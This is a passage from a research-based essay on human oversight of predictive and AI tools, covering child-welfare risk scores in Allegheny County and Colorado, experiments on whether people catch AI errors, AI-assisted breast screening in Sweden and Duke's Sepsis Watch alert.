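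Their theories were often right, but not always. Extra parents and alleged perpetrators in a report raised the score and extra children lowered it, but many workers believed that more people of any kind meant a higher score. One supervisor saw a score change from 14 to 7 with no apparent change in the information, and such surprises led some workers to distrust the tool altogether. The county's fear did have some basis, as one worker described holding back when entering allegations that might raise a score unfairly.

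Workers also followed scores they did not believe. An analytics team held monthly meetings about how often staff overrode the mandatory label. Workers did not know how many overrides were too many, but some sensed that they had made too many in certain months. One said, "you don't want to be accused of not using the tool". Workers also faced the opposite pressure, because the investigating caseworkers, who did not see the scores, complained about unnecessary investigations.

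The tool required a written explanation for overriding the label but not for accepting it. The designers intended this to make workers stop and think, but workers found it tedious. Those who used these explanations to criticise a score often got no reply, or a reply explaining why the score was right. Over time, workers discussed the tool's behaviour less among themselves, and they believed they had become less likely to disagree with it. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, the supervisors had the causal power to override, but the organisation was weakening their fitting intentions.

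Unlike someone showing automation bias, a supervisor who doubts a score but accepts it to avoid trouble has noticed the evidence against it. Better explanations or warnings about the tool's errors would not help much, since the supervisor already suspects an error. The county would have to change how it counts and discusses overrides.

Workers' accounts of the tool's influence were not always reliable. One screener said the score had never changed a recommendation. While the researchers were watching, the same screener switched to recommending an investigation after seeing a high score and explained, "I have to recommend it", although the score was below the level for the mandatory label.

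### Two ideas of risk

Part of the disagreement came from what the tool predicted. Workers wanted to know whether a child was safe now, so they asked whether there was food in the fridge, whether a parent was using drugs, and whether the child was often home alone. The tool predicted whether the child would enter foster care within two years, which is an imperfect sign of abuse. A teenager may enter care after a quarrel with a parent, and a child in danger may never enter it. One screener pointed out that only the county can remove a child, so its own involvement raises the risk the tool is meant to predict.

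The designers chose the longer period to balance workers' attention to immediate danger. This is a reasonable way to seek complementarity, in which a person and a machine together do better than either alone. But workers did not know how they were supposed to combine the two kinds of risk. Some thought they should not act on a two-year prediction at all. Others used the score when they were unsure or in a hurry, and one found it helpful when a dirty home might be prompting a moral judgement rather than a real concern about safety. Scores between 10 and 14 were the hardest to use, because they came with no reasons and pointed to no clear course of action.

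The difference also complicates the claim that the tool is more accurate than the workers. Cheng and colleagues estimated that following the score alone would have led to the right decision for 51.0 per cent of children, compared with 46.5 per cent for workers using the tool. But they counted an investigation as right if the child later entered foster care or someone soon reported the child again, and workers were not trying to predict either outcome. Low accuracy on this measure is therefore weak evidence of how well they recognised immediate danger.

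In a companion study, *Why Do I Care What's Similar?*, Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022) asked twelve of the screeners and supervisors about ten ideas for redesigning the tool. The most popular idea would let workers add or remove information and see how the score changed. All eight people who saw it thought it would help, for instance by letting them leave out a relative who had died or had no part in the child's life. Six of eight liked a screen that listed the factors that had influenced the score alongside those the tool could not use.

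The workers wanted more detail than a simple list would give. One screener, told that this was a mother's fourth report, wanted to know whether all four were about the same incident. Many were also uneasy with the basic assumptions of statistical prediction, such as judging a family by what had happened in similar cases. The workers were reacting to sketches, so the study shows what they wanted but not whether it would improve their decisions. An adjustable score might expose a mistake, but it would also make it easier to get a convenient answer, which the county had feared.

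### The dispute over race

Critics of the tool warned that a model trained on biased records would repeat the bias. Two findings about this seem to conflict. Cheng and colleagues found that workers reduced racial disparities that the score alone would have produced. But Rittenhouse and colleagues, cited in Grimon and Mills's *Better Together?* (2026), found that racial disparities fell when workers had an algorithm's support, which suggests that the tool can reduce bias in the workers' own decisions.

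The studies make different comparisons. Cheng and colleagues compared what workers did with what would have happened if the county had investigated every child with a score of 15 or more. Grimon and Mills describe Rittenhouse's method as similar to a before-and-after comparison. The figures from Cheng and colleagues cover both:

| Who decided | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap in percentage points |
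|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool, 2015–2016 | 52.5% | 41.2% | 11.3 |
| Workers with the tool, 2016–2018 | 61.8% | 52.8% | 9.0 |
| The score alone, 2016–2018 (hypothetical) | 71% | 51% | 20 |

Both findings can therefore be true. The gap was smaller after the tool arrived than before, and also much smaller than the score alone would have produced. A cut-off of 15 makes the score look worse than most others would, but workers' decisions were less unequal than the score alone at every cut-off Cheng and colleagues tried.

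Workers gave several reasons why their decisions were more equal than the scores. They thought the tool overrated families who had a lot of contact with public services, and Black families in the county had more such contact. Some also adjusted for bias in who gets reported. One screener described a white teenager who needed nine root canals and whose dentist had known for years that he was missing appointments. The screener believed the dentist had not reported the family because the boy was white. Other workers said they paid no attention to race. Cheng and colleagues interviewed the workers in 2021, about three years after the last decisions in the data, so these explanations are plausible but untested.

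It is less clear that the tool caused the gap to fall from 11.3 to 9.0 points. The county introduced it for everyone at once, other policies changed around the same time, and the calls may have changed too. Cheng and colleagues suggest that workers may have kept making decisions much as before, or that the tool may have prompted them to reflect on their own biases. Whatever the cause, workers could not have narrowed the gap by following the score more closely.

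In these figures, the racial gap narrowed because the investigation rate rose more for white children (nearly 12 points) than for Black children (about 9 points). De-Arteaga and colleagues, who selected their cases differently, found a slight fall for Black children and a slight rise for white children. The smallest gap is not necessarily the fairest, because some groups may need more help. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince's official evaluation in 2019 found that the tool reduced the racial gap in investigations but may have widened the gap in accuracy.

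Cheng and Chouldechova also compared Black and white families with the same score. Black families were more likely to be investigated at almost every score. The fault had more often given white families scores that were too high, and this, together with other features of the cases, could explain the difference.

Elsewhere, people's discretion has made disparities worse. In Kentucky, judges used a risk assessment when setting bail, and the recommended default for moderate-risk defendants was release without a cash payment. Alex Albright found in 2019 that judges overrode this default more often for Black defendants than for similar white ones. So keeping a person in charge doesn't guarantee fairness. In Allegheny County, workers often had relevant information that the tool lacked, and some were consciously looking for bias.

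### A randomised trial in Colorado

Grimon and Mills avoided the problems of a before-and-after comparison by running a randomised trial in a large Colorado county. For 17 months from November 2020, teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning to decide which families to investigate. They could see a risk score only for households that the researchers had chosen at random. The trial included 4,681 children.

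The tool had the same developers as Allegheny's and also scored the risk of foster care within two years on a scale from 1 to 20. It used past records but nothing about the current allegation. It had no mandatory label, and the teams could ignore the score, although their notes show that they consulted it in at least 73 per cent of cases.

Grimon and Mills measured the results with hospital records, which do not depend on the child-welfare agency's own decisions. They combined six kinds of hospital visit linked to abuse or neglect, including injuries and exposure to drugs, into an index of harm. Access to the score lowered this index by 0.05 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely children's results vary). That is about a ninth of the difference in this index between children who entered foster care during the trial and those who did not. Hospital admissions for injuries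 fell by 21 per cent.

The evidence is promising but not overwhelming. If the score had no effect, chance alone would produce a difference in the index at least this large in just under 5 per cent of trials, and a difference as large as the fall in injuries in about 7 per cent. Grimon and Mills chose the index's six measures in advance, but not the method of combining them. They found no clear effect on how often people reported the children again or how many entered foster care, though the trial was too small to rule out an effect on foster care.

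When teams could see a score, the children they did not investigate later suffered less harm. Surprisingly, the teams did not investigate more families or shift their investigations towards children with high scores. Grimon and Mills infer that the teams had become better at recognising which families they could safely leave alone.

One possible explanation comes from the teams' notes, which more often mentioned siblings, custody and what was new in the family's situation when a score was available. Grimon and Mills suggest that the score saved workers from having to piece together a family's history, so they could focus more on how the new allegation fitted into it. A long history might produce a high score even if the latest allegation did not amount to abuse or neglect under state law. The benefits were also concentrated in difficult cases, such as those where teams expressed uncertainty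 in their notes. This evidence is consistent with the explanation, but word counts cannot show what the workers were thinking.

Grimon and Mills could not legally test whether children would have done even better if the teams had simply followed the score, so they estimated what would have happened if the county had investigated the 30 per cent of children with the highest scores. Even on assumptions that favoured the algorithm, the teams using it did slightly better than the algorithm alone, though the difference could be due to chance. An algorithm acting alone would also have investigated far more Hispanic children and children from low-income families. The trial therefore gives good evidence that the teams did better with the score than without it, and weaker evidence that they did better than the score would have done alone.

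The results also matter for Allegheny's mandatory label. When the Colorado teams could not see the score, they missed some children at serious risk. Among children with a score of 20 whom the teams did not investigate, later harm was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average when the score was hidden, compared with about 0.1 when teams could see it. If workers already use a score this well, forcing them to investigate every high-scoring family would add many visits and prevent little further harm.

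Like the before-and-after studies, the trial suggests that the score reduces racial differences in who is investigated. Without the score, teams were much more likely to investigate low-scoring Black children than other low-scoring children, and with it the difference largely disappeared. But only 170 of the children were Black, so the size of this effect is very uncertain.

Working conditions in Colorado differed from those in Allegheny in ways that may have mattered. The Colorado workers knew what kinds of information went into the score, and their training included examples of cases where the score should not determine the decision. They met as a group to discuss each family, and they faced no penalty for ignoring the tool. Allegheny's workers had to guess what went into the score and felt that someone was counting their overrides. The trial did not vary these conditions, so it cannot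 show how much each contributed.

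## Experiments on whether people catch a machine's mistakes

Researchers could not legally use the Colorado risk score to make decisions without a person, but in a laboratory they can compare the person alone, the machine alone and the two together. They can also plant mistakes in the machine's output and count the ones people catch.

### Better than the person, or better than both

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) separates two results that people often confuse. Human augmentation means people do better with AI than without it. Synergy, the paper's term for complementarity, means the pair does better than either the person or the AI alone. Researchers measure synergy by subtracting the better of the two solo scores from the pair's score.

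Vaccaro and colleagues give an example in which people did two tasks with the help of an AI that was right 73 per cent of the time on both. People spotting fake hotel reviews scored 55 per cent alone and 69 per cent with the AI, which was still worse than the AI alone. People classifying pictures of birds scored 81 per cent alone and 90 per cent with the AI, which was better than either alone. A company that compared only its staff's results before and after buying the AI would see an improvement on both tasks and miss this difference.

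Augmentation is still the more useful measure when law or ethics rules out leaving the decision to a machine. But if the machine could do the job alone, an employer who adds a person to improve accuracy is assuming complementarity.

Researchers can measure appropriate reliance in cases where the person's first answer differs from the AI's. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) measures how often people accept the AI's advice when it is right and how often they accept it when it is wrong. Someone who accepts 80 per cent of the right advice and 20 per cent of the wrong advice can tell them apart to some extent, while someone who accepts 80 per cent of both is merely complying.

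### Why a better machine is harder to oversee

Suppose an overseer checks 1,000 outputs, catching 70 per cent of the errors and wrongly challenging 5 per cent of the good outputs. The table shows her results with a system that is wrong 10 per cent of the time and an improved one that is wrong 1 per cent of the time. The last row assumes that she replaces every output she challenges, which corrects the bad ones and spoils the good ones.

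| | 10% of outputs wrong | 1% of outputs wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Errors she catches | 70 | 7 |
| Errors she misses | 30 | 3 |
| False alarms | 45 | about 50 |
| Share of her challenges that are justified | 61% | 12% |
| Wrong outputs without her | 100 | 10 |
| Wrong outputs after her changes | 75 | about 53 |

Improving the system was worthwhile, because far fewer errors now get past her. But only one in eight of her challenges is justified, and if she acts on all of them, she makes a very good system much worse. At her skill level, acting on every challenge does more harm than good once the system is wrong less than about one time in fifteen. She can avoid this by investigating each challenge before she changes anything, but then she spends most of her time on outputs that were fine. After so many false alarms, colleagues may also stop listening to her.

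Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, analyse this kind of work with signal detection theory, which separates two things that affect an overseer's results. Sensitivity is how well she can tell errors from good outputs. Response bias is how readily she reports an error, given the same evidence. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives the standard formulas:

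- sensitivity: d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)
- response bias: c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The hit rate is the share of errors the overseer catches, and the false-alarm rate is the share of good outputs she challenges. The function z turns a proportion into a position on a bell curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. The overseer in the example has a sensitivity of about 2.2 and a bias of about 0.6. A positive bias means she needs fairly strong evidence before she challenges anything.

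She could reduce the false alarms by demanding stronger evidence, but then she would miss more errors. To be right in half of her challenges to the improved system, she would have to be so cautious that she caught only about three of the ten errors. To catch more errors without raising more false alarms, she would need to be better at telling errors from correct results, and better information, more time or more expertise might help with that.

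People become more cautious about reporting what they are looking for when it is rare. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, analysed an experiment in which students sorted pictures of white blood cells into cancerous and healthy. When 10 per cent of the cells were cancerous, the students missed 51.1 per cent of them on average. A majority vote of seven students missed even more. If each person is more likely to be wrong than right about a cancerous cell, a majority is even more likely to be wrong, so adding overseers would not help. These students were judging cells rather than an AI's outputs, but the mistakes an overseer looks for in a good AI system are also rare.

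The errors that remain after engineers improve a system are probably harder to notice, and because there are fewer of them, it is harder to tell how good an overseer is. If 1,000 outputs contain only ten errors, an overseer who catches 70 per cent in the long run has about a 30 per cent chance of catching either five or fewer, or nine or more, so a manager could easily mistake luck for skill. A test that counts only the errors people catch also rewards those who challenge everything, so *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* recommends mixing in statements that are surprising but true.

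### Experiments before today's models

For *Disparate Interactions* (2019), Green and Chen recruited 554 people in June 2018 through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each participant read short profiles of 25 criminal defendants and estimated how likely each defendant was to miss their trial or be arrested again if released. Some participants, chosen at random, also saw a risk score. The defendants were real people whom courts had released, so the researchers knew what had happened and could pay bonuses for accuracy.

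The score was only moderately good. It would rank a defendant who broke the terms of release as riskier than one who did not about 67 per cent of the time. Even so, participants who saw the score predicted less accurately than the score did. More confident participants tended to be less accurate, and participants' opinions of the score's accuracy were unrelated to its actual accuracy.

Green and Chen also measured how far the score moved people's predictions. For example, if a defendant's score was 60 per cent, and people who had not seen it estimated the risk at 40 per cent while people who had seen it estimated 50 per cent, the score's influence was one half. When the score pointed towards a higher risk, its influence was 25.9 per cent stronger for Black defendants than for white ones. Participants were 36.4 per cent more likely to predict a risk higher than the score when the defendant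 was Black.

Later in 2019, Green and Chen published a second study, *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, which added loan applications and tested several ways of presenting the score and organising the task. Almost every version made people more accurate than they were without the score. None led people to rely on the score more when it was accurate and less when it was not, and none removed the racial bias.

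The participants were not judges or loan officers, and in the 2018 experiment they had little chance of improving on the score, because the profiles added only the defendant's race and sex to the five facts that the model used. Allegheny's hotline workers, by contrast, could look up records that the tool had failed to read. A person and a machine together can outperform the machine alone only if the person has information the machine lacks, or at least makes different mistakes.

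Advice from a machine can also lead people to use less of that knowledge. *Will Humans-in-the-Loop Become Borgs?* (Fügener, Grahl and colleagues, 2021) combined experiments with a mathematical model and simulations. People who received AI advice became more accurate individually, but their answers became more alike, and they contributed less of the knowledge that the AI lacked. In the simulations, groups of people with AI advice did far worse than groups without it. A group is often more accurate than its members because their different mistakes partly cancel out. If everyone follows the same AI, they share its mistakes, so asking ten people is little better than asking one. The researchers suggested giving people different advice to preserve the variety in their answers.

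Vaccaro and colleagues combined 370 comparisons from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They expressed each difference in standard deviations so that they could average results from experiments with different scoring. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

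The result depended strongly on whether the person or the AI was better at the task alone. When the person was better, the pair outperformed both the person and the AI working alone, by 0.46. When the AI was better, the pair did worse than the AI alone, by 0.54. In more than 95 per cent of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI, which would explain the difference between the hotel-review and bird results, but they have not tested this directly.

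Pairs also did worse on decisions, where people chose from a fixed set of options, than on creative tasks such as writing. The average for creative tasks was slightly positive, but it came from only 34 comparisons and could have been due to chance.

The method makes human-AI pairs look slightly worse than they are, because each pair has to beat whichever of the person and the AI scored higher alone. In a small experiment, that higher score may be partly luck. This is unlikely to explain the whole loss, especially where the AI was clearly better than people.

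### Experiments with generative AI

Most of the systems in those experiments made simple predictions. In October 2026, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone published a new analysis in *AutoAnalysis*. It covered only generative AI and had almost no studies in common with the old one. AI agents found the papers, read them and extracted the results, while the researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage. The agents collected 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers.

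The pattern was much the same. People with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.35 worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. Only 171 of the comparisons included the AI working alone, so the second figure is much less certain than the first. The analysis included only peer-reviewed experiments, which take time to appear, so many must have used models weaker than today's. If newer models outperform people on more tasks, people will probably gain more from using them but find it harder to improve on what the models do alone.

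A trial with doctors shows how large the gap between augmentation and complementarity can be. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes how Goh and colleagues gave 50 doctors difficult written cases to diagnose. One group used its usual reference sources, and the other could also use GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023. The median score was 74 per cent without GPT-4 and 76 per cent with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent. The trial did not establish why the doctors gained so little from GPT-4, though they may have asked it poor questions or dismissed answers that contradicted their first impressions.

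Other experiments in Sánchez's review tested what happens when the machine is wrong. In one, 27 radiologists rated mammograms (X-ray images of the breast) with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7 per cent of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. The most experienced did better, but their figure still fell from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent. Real systems make far fewer errors than this one did, so the experiment shows that experts can be misled, but not how often this happens in hospitals.

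An AI's failure to flag a problem can also mislead people. Ten readers from England's breast-screening service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI failed to mark, the readers' median detection rate was 71 per cent without the prompts and 39 per cent with them. This is what Skitka called an omission error, here made by professionals.

Training does not reliably prevent such errors. In another trial, 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI used a language model to help with six cases. Doctors whose model gave planted errors in three of the cases reasoned less accurately than those whose model did not. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may still have helped. Sánchez also describes an experiment in which the same wrong advice did about as much damage when doctors thought it came from a human expert as when they thought it came from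 a machine.

Checking a finished text also seems to be hard. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study by Biro and colleagues in which doctors reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients. The doctors caught only about a quarter to a third of the errors the researchers had planted, and were about as likely to miss an omission as a false statement. The overseer in the example above did better, catching 70 per cent.

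### Explanations, friction and answering first

Designers usually try to help people catch errors by having the AI explain itself. Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 analysis found that explanations made no significant difference, but in the 2026 analysis, people gained more from AI when it explained its answers. That result is only a correlation across experiments, and it concerns how much people improved, not whether a person and AI together beat the AI alone. If an AI is usually right, an explanation that only persuades people to agree with it will raise their scores without helping them notice its mistakes.

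Sánchez notes that many explanations are approximations that software computes after the prediction, and that different methods can give contradictory explanations of the same output. An explanation is more useful if it makes the output quicker to check. For example, a mark on a mammogram shows the radiologist where to look, but a fluent paragraph in favour of a diagnosis is harder to check because the doctor may have to work through the whole case again.

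Another approach is to make it harder to accept the AI's answer without thinking. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested such "cognitive forcing functions" on 199 people, who had to make a meal healthier by replacing an ingredient. Some had to answer before they saw the AI's answer, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked. Other groups received the AI's suggestion with an ordinary explanation, or had no AI.

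Participants accepted fewer of the AI's wrong suggestions with the forcing functions than with explanations alone. But they gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced this error most, so a company that chooses a design by asking users what they like would tend to reject the most effective one. The forcing functions also helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than people who don't.

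Friction also works only if people can judge the answer once they stop to think. Yang and Ma (2026), in *Capability-Conditioned Scaffolding for Professional Human–LLM Collaboration*, argue that these designs rely on people knowing when they lack the expertise to judge an answer. A lawyer reading an AI's summary of a medical report may understand every sentence and still be unable to tell which one is wrong. Yang and Ma propose that the AI should intervene more in subjects the user doesn't know well. They have tested whether models follow instructions to do this, but not whether people then make better decisions.

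Of the three forcing functions, answering before seeing the AI's answer has the clearest additional benefit, because it leaves a record of the person's own judgement. It also keeps the AI's recommendation from influencing that judgement. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) warns that a recommendation can change how much evidence a person requires before deciding, even if overall accuracy stays the same. A doctor who sees "probably benign" may require less evidence to conclude that a lump is harmless and more to conclude that it isn't. An employer could also combine the two answers without letting the person revise theirs, an approach *Beyond AI advice* argues for. This would also preserve the independent knowledge that Fügener and colleagues saw disappearing.

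If a task takes ten minutes alone and three with an AI, someone who must answer alone before seeing the AI's answer will need more than ten minutes, and the AI no longer saves any labour. A required wait takes less time, but the delay adds up over hundreds of cases. Employers will probably accept these delays only for a small number of important decisions.

Practice with known errors might be a cheaper way to help people catch an AI's mistakes. Epping and colleagues ran a second experiment on DiagnosUs, an app where people label medical images and receive feedback on some of them. Of the images that needed labels, 20 per cent always showed cancerous cells. People missed fewer of these when half of the feedback images showed cancerous cells than when 20 per cent did. An organisation could similarly plant known errors among an AI's outputs so that overseers see errors more often. Part of the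 effect comes from people becoming more willing to report a problem, so managers would need to watch for more false alarms.

### Dividing the work in breast screening

All these remedies leave the person to check an answer the machine has already given. A large Swedish trial divided the work differently. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each screening mammogram. In the trial, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, an AI marked suspicious areas and gave each examination a risk score. Examinations with low or intermediate scores went to one radiologist, and those with high scores went to two. About 90 per cent went to one, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*.

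*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) reports the final results of a trial that randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to screening with AI or to the usual two readers. Radiologists found 80.5 per cent of cancers at screening with AI, compared with 73.8 per cent without it. The remaining cancers were diagnosed before the next screening or within two years. Radiologists correctly cleared 98.5 per cent of healthy women in both groups. With AI, their reading workload fell by 44 per cent.

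In the detection example, this division may matter more than an extra check because cancer is rare among the women screened. Only about seven women in every 1,000 in the trial had a cancer that doctors found at screening or afterwards, so a second radiologist who reads every image spends nearly all that time on healthy women. If, for example, the AI put 100 of those 1,000 women in the high-risk group, and six of the seven cancers were among them, the second radiologist would read 100 images, of which 6 per cent show cancer, instead of 1,000 images, of which 0.7 per cent do. Radiologists can then give the most attention to the images that need it. The AI's marks also give them something specific and quick to check.

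The updated analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues also found that human-AI pairs did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task, even compared with whichever of them performed better alone. This too is a correlation, and their 2024 analysis found only three experiments that assigned the parts in advance.

An extra check can also work, provided it is independent. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, in which two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's score was above a set level, the case went to a discussion even if neither radiologist noticed anything. This found more cancers than two radiologists alone, but it required extra discussions and did not reduce the number of readings. In this study the machine was checking people, who make more errors than a good machine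 would.

In the trial by Gommers and colleagues, radiologists working with AI did better than two radiologists without it. The trial did not test the AI alone, so it cannot show whether the combination also beats the AI, as strict complementarity requires. In ScreenTrustCAD, the AI alone found about 98 per cent as many cancers as two radiologists, according to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, while one radiologist plus the AI found 104 per cent as many. The Gommers trial also introduced the risk scores and the marks together, so it cannot show how much each contributed. It did not measure deaths from breast cancer or how many of the extra cancers would never have caused harm.

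The danger of dividing the work this way is that the AI may give a woman with cancer a low score. Only one radiologist then looks at her mammogram, with no mark to draw attention to the tumour, and the English readers missed more cancers in that situation. If this had happened often in Sweden, doctors would have found more cancers between screenings. They found 82 such cancers in the AI group and 93 in the other group. The difference could be due to chance, but the result met the trial's goal of showing that AI would not raise the rate by more than 20 per cent.

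## Nurses and a sepsis alert: the work of making a prediction usable

In November 2018, the emergency department at Duke University Hospital in North Carolina began using Sepsis Watch, an AI system designed to identify patients who had sepsis or were likely to develop it. A nurse saw the system's predictions, but only a doctor could act on them. In the large Swedish screening trial, by contrast, the radiologists who saw the AI's marks also judged the images.

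Sepsis is an extreme reaction to an infection that can damage organs and kill. It often develops within hours, and no single test confirms it. Elish (2018) found in *The Stakes of Uncertainty* that doctors often relied on instinct to diagnose it, partly because blood cultures can take a day or two to reveal an infection. Treatment is more straightforward. Doctors follow a checklist, called a bundle, that includes blood tests and antibiotics. Doctors at Duke thought most failures came from not completing this checklist rather than from missing the sepsis, so the designers made the app track each step of treatment as well as predict risk.

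### From the score to the phone call

Every hour, the model used each patient's medical history, vital signs, laboratory results and medication to estimate the chance that they would meet the hospital's definition of sepsis within four hours. The app showed high-risk patients on red cards and patients who already met the definition on black ones. Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues (2020) report in *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* that, on an average day, about 7 patients were at high risk and about 14 met the definition.

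The app's users were rapid response nurses, critical-care specialists who help with patients in trouble anywhere in the hospital. On each 12-hour shift, one of them carried a tablet with the app and monitored the emergency department remotely, alongside other duties. The nurse phoned the attending physician, the senior doctor responsible for the patient, about every patient with a red or black card. If the doctor agreed that the patient needed treatment for sepsis, the nurse checked that emergency staff completed the bundle. Nurses could not diagnose sepsis, and the doctors did not see the app.

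Duke put nurses between the model and the doctors because an earlier warning system had overwhelmed staff. *The Human Body is a Black Box* (Sendak, Futoma and colleagues, 2019) reports that the earlier system produced more than 100 pop-ups a day for some high-risk patients, and that staff cancelled 86 per cent of its notifications. The new system raised false alarms too. A patient's card turned red when the risk score passed 60 per cent, but only about 20 per cent of patients with red cards were developing sepsis.

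The model produced scores without explanations. The designers accepted this because they cared more about accuracy, and because the treatment for sepsis is much the same whatever caused it. But doctors who got a call wanted to know why the patient was on the list. *AI Can Help Patients—but Only If Doctors Understand It* reports that Dina Sarro, one of the nurses, recalled having no good answer.

Sometimes the call told doctors only what they already suspected. One complained of getting a call an hour after every order for blood cultures. The complaint had some basis. *Machine learning for early detection of sepsis*, the Duke team's test of the model, counted patients as septic only if they had an order for blood cultures as well as signs of inflammation and organ failure. Doctors order cultures when they suspect an infection, so the model was partly predicting their suspicions. This also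 makes its accuracy harder to interpret. If doctors overlooked a patient's sepsis and nobody ordered cultures, the model's failure to flag that patient would not count as a miss.

### Repair work

The calls reversed the usual chain of command, in which doctors tell nurses what to do. One nurse remembered thinking, "Are you kidding me?" (Hao, 2023, *How an AI tool for fighting hospital deaths actually worked*). The nurses and the emergency doctors worked in different parts of the hospital, and many had never met.

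In *Repairing Innovation*, a 2020 report for the research institute Data & Society, Elish and Watkins call what the nurses did next repair work. A new technology disrupts routines and relationships, and people have to build new ones before it is useful. The nurses were fitting procedure to circumstance, which Suchman thought no designer could finish doing in advance. The evidence comes from an anthropologist's interviews and observation at the hospital, and from a separate study, *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows* (Sandhu, Lin and colleagues, 2020), based on interviews with eight of the nurses and seven emergency doctors.

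Nurses did much of the repair work in their phone calls to doctors. They often grouped several patients from one area of the department into one call and avoided calling just before a shift change. Some began by asking whether it was a good time. One described mentioning the patient's cough and the treatment already started before asking, "Are you thinking sepsis?" The details showed that the nurse had read the chart, and the question left the diagnosis to the doctor. Data & Society's *Disruption and Repair* adds that nurses asked after doctors' well-being to gauge their mood. The head nurses held pizza parties to win over their own colleagues.

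The design team had not planned for nurses to review charts, but nurses started opening the patient's record before calling the doctor so that they could answer the doctor's questions. They looked at the patient's original complaint, test results, medication and, above all, emergency staff's notes. Sendak and colleagues think staff may have trusted the model too much at first and adjusted with experience. By the time Sandhu and colleagues described the system, chart review had become a standard step.

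The nurse still could not see the patient. A doctor at the bedside might recognise a flare-up of lung disease, which some doctors said the model mistook for sepsis. A sound decision could therefore draw on the score, the chart and what the doctor saw at the bedside, but nobody had all three at first hand, so the nurse and doctor had to combine what they knew by phone.

This care took time. When a patient had just arrived and the chart was nearly empty, some nurses waited until they had enough information to feel confident calling. A doctor who was busy resuscitating someone might be out of reach for an hour or two. Before the launch, half of the patients who developed sepsis in the department met the definition within about two hours of arriving, so these delays could use up the early warning the model was supposed to provide.

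Doctors were divided about the calls. They paid more attention to a person than to a pop-up, but one described every call as "completely disruptive to workflow", and calls that told them nothing new irritated them most. After the interviews, Duke stopped requiring nurses to call if the doctor had clearly ruled out sepsis or already started treatment.

Repair does not always lead to a working routine. Ruckenstein's *The Darker Qualities of Repair* describes how doctors in Finland had to make corrective clicks and devise workarounds after a health-data platform called Apotti was introduced. Disruptions persisted despite these efforts. At Duke, by contrast, nurses could report problems to a committee that could change the system.

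### Skills, training and recognition

The nurses told Sandhu and colleagues that the job required good clinical judgement, knowledge of sepsis, experience of critical care and the confidence to talk to senior doctors they didn't know. Computer skills mattered little because the app was simple. They also thought a nurse unfamiliar with sepsis might rely too heavily on the model. Elish had met a nurse who expected such tools to be most useful to newer staff, but those staff may also be the least able to check the predictions.

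Duke trained the nurses in person. They reviewed how to diagnose and treat sepsis, practised on a version of the app with invented patients, and had one-to-one support in the hospital during the first two weeks. The doctors, who would only receive calls, heard about the system at staff meetings and by email. In the early weeks, some doctors did not know who was calling or why, and some feared a malpractice suit if they declined treatment and the patient then developed sepsis. The nurses had to deal with this confusion as well.

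Unlike Braverman's machinists, these nurses gained a skill, becoming expert at assessing sepsis from records alone. Nurses traditionally assess patients in person. Several were proud of the role and enjoyed the detective work. One preferred it to turning and cleaning patients on the ward, work that others still had to do. The interviews may make the nurses sound happier than they were, because hospital leaders invited the participants and three of the eight nurses had helped develop the system.

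Elish and Watkins argue that organisations tend to hide and undervalue this kind of work, while admiring those who build the model. Royer (2020), in a summary also titled *Repairing Innovation*, highlights the need to pay health workers properly for the new expertise. Duke did recognise some of the labour. It created a full-time post to support the frontline staff and liaise between departments, and its team estimated that the whole project took about 8,000 hours of staff time, not counting students and other trainees. But the nurses on shift fitted the monitoring and calls around their existing duties. Another hospital could copy the software without budgeting for this daily work, because it does not appear in a description of the model.

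### Whether patients did better

Duke used six months of 2018 as its baseline. In that period, 51 per cent of patients who developed sepsis in the emergency department received the three main items of the bundle within three hours, and 8.9 per cent died in hospital. Sendak and colleagues published these figures in preparation for a before-and-after study, with completion of the bundle as its main measure and deaths as a secondary one. A later review, *Exploring the Potentials of Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management*, presents some of these figures as evidence that the system improved care, although they describe patients treated before it existed.

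Hospital managers, who had backed the project and so were not neutral judges, told Elish and Watkins that Sepsis Watch had "dramatically improved" care. Hao reported a dramatic fall in deaths, but on anecdotal evidence. The designers had set a more modest goal, which was to manage sepsis better and not necessarily to reduce deaths. Better management may not reduce deaths, because giving antibiotics very early may not help and can mean treating people who don't need them.

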